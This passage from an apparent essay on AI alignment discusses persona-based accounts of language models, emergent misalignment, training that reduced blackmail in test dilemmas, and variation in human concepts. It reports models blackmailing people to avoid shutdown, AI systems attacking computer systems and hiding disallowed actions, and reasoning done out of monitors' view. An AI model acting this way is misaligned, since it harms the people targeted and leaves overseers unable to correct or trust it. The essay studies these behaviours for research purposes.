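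*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a different account of how language models work. A model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, examples of reckless financial advice suggest a reckless or malicious character, who probably lies too. The insecure code for a security class would have no such effect, because a decent character would also provide it. Training a model on one trait would then also bring out the traits that tend to accompany it in the characters people write about. Training on the habits of a charming thief might make a model steal without making it cruel, but a model with only one good-bad variable could not represent such a character.

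Alternatively, the bad training may simply affect questions that the model already treats as similar to the training examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misbehavior spreads unevenly. The activity a question produced in the model before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. The training also changed the model's activity in overlapping ways on the training examples and the test questions. These results would occur if misbehavior spread by similarity, as ratings did in Wynn and colleagues' program, but also if one good-bad variable influenced some answers more than others.

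The mediation condition suggests a better test, in which researchers train many copies of a model on different mixtures of good and bad examples and compare how recklessly the copies handle money with how often they lie. If a single variable accounts for the connection, reckless copies should lie no more often than careful copies with the same value of that variable. If they do lie more often, the variable leaves out something that the two kinds of misbehavior share. Even if the variable passed this test, it would describe the model's own behavior, and researchers would still have to compare it with what people mean by "good".

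### How far training in good behavior carries over

A single good-bad variable should also make narrow training in good behavior spread to other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that such training doesn't always spread. They tested Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. After they trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%.

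A model can have the concept of blackmail, apply it correctly to its own situation, and still commit blackmail. In one example, a model reasons that using someone's affair against them "could be considered blackmail", then does it anyway because being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its assigned goal.

Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values worked much better. The assistant in these examples still declined every temptation, but the trained model's rate of misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with around 85 million tokens, or word fragments, of such examples. This makes sense because actions alone leave the goals behind them uncertain. The learner can use an assistant's stated reasons to tell whether the assistant declines to blackmail someone because it cares about the victim or because it expects to be caught.

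Training on quite different situations also worked. In one set of examples, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior in the original tests as much as 85 million tokens of direct practice had. The model trained on them also did best overall on a broader audit, while direct practice brought no real improvement in situations unlike those it covered. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

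Good advice was nothing new for a model that usually behaves well, yet training on it changed the model's behavior in other areas too. This counts against the objection that the examples of refusing to blackmail people hardly shifted a single good-bad variable because the model already behaved that way.

These results give some support to Wentworth's view that values are easier to learn once the right concepts are in place. Claude Sonnet 4 had already been trained on a large amount of human text, and a comparatively tiny set of explained judgments changed its behavior in situations unlike the examples. But Kutasov and colleagues had no comparison system that lacked human concepts, so we can't tell how much those concepts contributed. The experiments also measured only whether a model avoids certain clearly bad actions, which is much less than capturing everything a person values.

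In another experiment, training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced their blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed people less often. More training text tended to improve all three results, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused another, though it could mean that models act on what they have learned about good behavior.

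The models also answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models were not fully attached to the Claude character. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's distinction between wiring in a goal and tracking "quoted human concepts", since a model can learn what Claude is supposed to value as a fact about Claude without having those values wired in as its own goals.

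Lindsey (2026) later reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalized and others didn't, and who tested mainly small and medium-sized models.

Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. A system that tries to hide what it has done probably represents, in some form, that people would object. This is becoming harder to check by reading what a model writes, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Lindsey's team therefore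 puts more effort into monitoring models' internal activity.

No experiment can yet show how well a model's values would carry over to a system far more intelligent than any person. The March 2026 post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts Marks and colleagues' account as roughly true, but argues that it offers little reassurance about such a system. The training data contain no real superintelligent AI systems, so a model would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude would behave. Its extrapolation might differ from what people would want after reflection, because model extrapolation and human reflection have different built-in tendencies. A reader replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either. This is true, but people might accept the results of their own reflection as the right standard for their values, and they have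 no similar reason to accept a model's.

### People who mean different things by the same word

Wynn and colleagues compared language models with averages over many people, and Anthropic compares Claude with a written standard. The pointers problem is about the latent variables in one person's world model, which may differ from the average.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people's concepts differ, even for ordinary nouns. They asked 1,799 Americans which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions about one animal or politician, then answered them all again. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so the differences between people were not just due to carelessness.

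A statistical model sorted the participants into groups with similar patterns of answers. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two people picked at random were in the same group ranged from 14% to 70% across animals and from 13% to 33% across politicians.

Marti and colleagues also report that any two people agreed on average 50% of the time, and only 33% of the time for one concept. But if a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. These figures must therefore measure something else, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

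In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians, and the model found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting. People may disagree more about words like "graceful" and "interesting" because both express some approval. But "humble" usually expresses approval too, and people mostly agreed that it doesn't describe Trump.

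People with the same latents can still judge similarity differently. Two people can know the same facts about penguins, and one may compare them to chickens because both are birds, while the other compares them to whales because both live in the sea. Wynn and colleagues' program used such judgments to generalize from familiar actions to new ones. If Alice and her neighbor find different actions similar, a program that has learned from the same ratings should make different predictions for each. Averaging 20 people's ratings, or many people's similarity scores, hides this difference.

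Most people seem unaware of these differences. When actual agreement was about 80% or lower, participants in the first experiment thought that roughly two thirds of people would answer as they did, even when hardly anyone did. So if Alice tells Bob that she wants loyal friends, her confidence that he understands her is poor evidence that he has her concept of loyalty. He would learn more by asking her which of her friends have been loyal, and when.
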